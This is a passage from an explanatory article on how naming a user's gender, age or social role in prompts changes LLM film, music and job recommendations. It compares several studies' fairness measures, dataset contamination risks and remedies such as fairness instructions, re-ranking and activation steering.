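| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 → 0.148 | 0.024 → 0.012 | 0.406 → 0.415 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.200 → 0.208 | 0.050 → 0.036 | 0.310 → 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.207 → 0.221 | 0.050 → 0.048 | 0.241 → 0.198 |

The description fits the film results, where scores moved by at most 0.016, some up and some down. In the music test, Ministral-8B's score fell by a third, which Rampisela and colleagues suggest may be due to the model's relatively high gender bias. But Qwen2.5-7B's score also fell by 18%, far more than chance could explain with 16,611 users. Each prompt named all three attributes at once, so their effects can't be separated.

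All four models got worse at recommending jobs with the attributes, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by half. There were very few successes, though. GLM-4-9B suggested at least one suitable title to about 28 people without the attributes and 17 with them. That drop could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that degree and experience make little difference.

This study seems to contradict the others mainly because Rampisela and colleagues compared average quality, while the other studies compared lists. As the five-film example shows, lists can change a great deal, getting better for one woman and worse for another, while the average stays the same, so both findings can be true of the same model.

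The datasets and prompts probably contribute as well. A prompt with 20 films gives the model much more information than the name of one director, and the films may already suggest the user's gender, so stating it adds little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gan and Dong used 25 films and still found large changes. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists prompt templates, decoding settings and similarity measures among the factors that can affect results. Results can also depend on how the prompt conveys the attribute, the subject of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026).

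A study that reported the overlap, the NDCG of both lists and the effect of rewording for the same users would settle much of this disagreement.

### Unfair, or what the user asked for?

Someone who writes "I'm 70, what would people my age enjoy?" wants the model to use their age, so the model has failed if the list stays the same. A company may also add a user's age to the prompt without asking, even though that user never requested recommendations based on age. The prompts may be nearly identical, so overlap scores cannot distinguish the two cases. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), which uses the same test, therefore warns that differences between lists are not in themselves evidence of discrimination.

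The neutral list is also a questionable standard because it may suit some groups better than others. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) points out that the choice of reference list influences what looks unfair. If the neutral list is poor for older users, a list that differs from it when the prompt gives their age may be an improvement.

For films, a reasonable rule is to object to the use of a sensitive attribute when the user didn't ask for it to count and the resulting list matches that user's later choices less well. Deldjoo and Di Noia's argument supports something like this rule. The rule works less well for jobs, where past choices may themselves reflect stereotyped adverts.

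### Job titles for students, parents and pensioners

Job seekers rarely state their gender, but they may well reveal it indirectly. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) therefore replaced "this user" in the prompt with a pronoun or with a social role that suggests an age. They gave three open models ten past applications from each of 300 people and asked for five job titles.

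Pronouns had little effect. With Gemma 2 9B, the similarity to the neutral list differed by only 0.06 between "her", "him" and "them", but by 0.57 between the most and least affected roles. The roles also changed how closely the suggested titles matched the jobs that people had really applied for, on a score of similarity in meaning:

| Description in the prompt | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
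|---|---|---|---|
| this user | 0.439 | 0.419 | 0.393 |
| a working professional | 0.433 | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| a college student | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.383 |
| a parent of young children | 0.398 | 0.406 | 0.324 |
| a senior citizen | 0.396 | 0.413 | 0.357 |

These scores show that a few words about a person can outweigh ten real applications. A student who wants part-time work may welcome that, but it is much harder to defend for parents, where Mistral's score fell by 17%, because having young children doesn't change what someone is qualified to do. The scores don't measure how well the models serve real students or pensioners, because every person got every label, true or not. A 50-year-old nurse, for example, would have been described as "a college student" in one of the prompts.

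These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the largest commercial models may rely more on the user's history. A company that uses one for job recommendations should run this test itself, with accurate labels for its users.

### Films the model may have read about already

ML-1M has been public since 2003, so a language model's training text may include the ratings, the users' details or both. If it includes the ratings, the model may have already seen those held out for testing, and a high NDCG may partly reflect memorization. The neutral prompt might not be neutral either, because the model could link a distinctive set of films to the user's recorded gender. Splitting the ratings by date does not solve this, since they are all older than the models.

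Even if a model's training data excludes the dataset itself, it will include many reviews and lists of famous films. Zhang and colleagues chose popular singers and directors because they were more likely to appear in ChatGPT's training data. This helps the model make sensible recommendations, but the results may not apply to obscure films or new job adverts. The best check is to repeat the test on ratings made after the model's training ended.

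### Instructions, re-ranking and retraining

The simplest remedy is to leave the attribute out of the prompt. In Gan and Dong's test, this would reduce both the change in the list and its shift towards the group's favourites to zero, because both are measured against the list produced without the attribute. But the model could still infer gender from the user's history, and omitting the attribute would be wrong for users who want it to affect their recommendations.

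Another option is to instruct the model to be fair. Rotar and colleagues told models to reflect on possible biases and avoid favouring any group. Their best result was for Llama 3.1 8B and job titles, where differences between the four roles in similarity to the neutral list shrank by 74%. They describe recommendation quality as comparable. But their text and table of quality scores are inconsistent about which column belongs to which instruction, and on either reading Llama's score fell by at least 8% for all four roles. Smaller differences could also mean that every role's list had moved equally far from the neutral one.

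Telling a model to avoid gender bias can also make it overcorrect. When the prompt for news recommendations used "her" and included this instruction, the model recommended disproportionately many stories about women, such as women's sport. With "him" or "them", the recommendations stayed largely the same. A reader who had shown no interest in those stories would get them because of a pronoun, which the instruction was meant to prevent.

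Gan and Dong instead re-rank the finished list. They ask for 30 titles, keep the first five in place, and order the others by

$$\alpha\,r+(1-\alpha)(1-\phi)$$

where *r* is higher for titles the model put nearer the top, φ is the title's popularity in the user's group, and α is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how typical the user's history is of the group. They then show the first 20. Across the six tests, the shift towards the group's favourites fell by 62%, from 0.061 to 0.023, and average NDCG slipped from 0.496 to 0.487. The first result is partly built in, since the formula pushes down the very films that the measure counts. It also penalises a woman who loves films that are popular with women.

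*FAIDER* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing from a set of candidate items. Changing the user's attribute had 20% to 45% less effect with its softer version than with FACTER, an older method that repairs the prompt. The softer version also ranked films and products better than FACTER did, with an NDCG close to that of the untreated model. On MovieLens, however, it found fewer of the films users wanted than the untreated model did.

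Companies with access to the model's weights can do more. Li and colleagues mention UP5, which learns a prompt designed to make the recommendations counterfactually fair. Companies can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Rotar and colleagues object that such methods take a lot of computing and don't help people who want to correct their own recommendations.

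Changing a language model's activations to reduce the effect of gender can make its recommendations differ more by gender. Lu and colleagues found the direction in which the activations move when "woman" replaces "man" in the prompt, and removed it while the model was running. In Qwen3-32B on MovieLens, this cut the difference in activations between the two prompts to about an eighth of its former size, but the difference between the recommendation lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76. As with ordinary embeddings, fairness should be judged by the recommendation lists.
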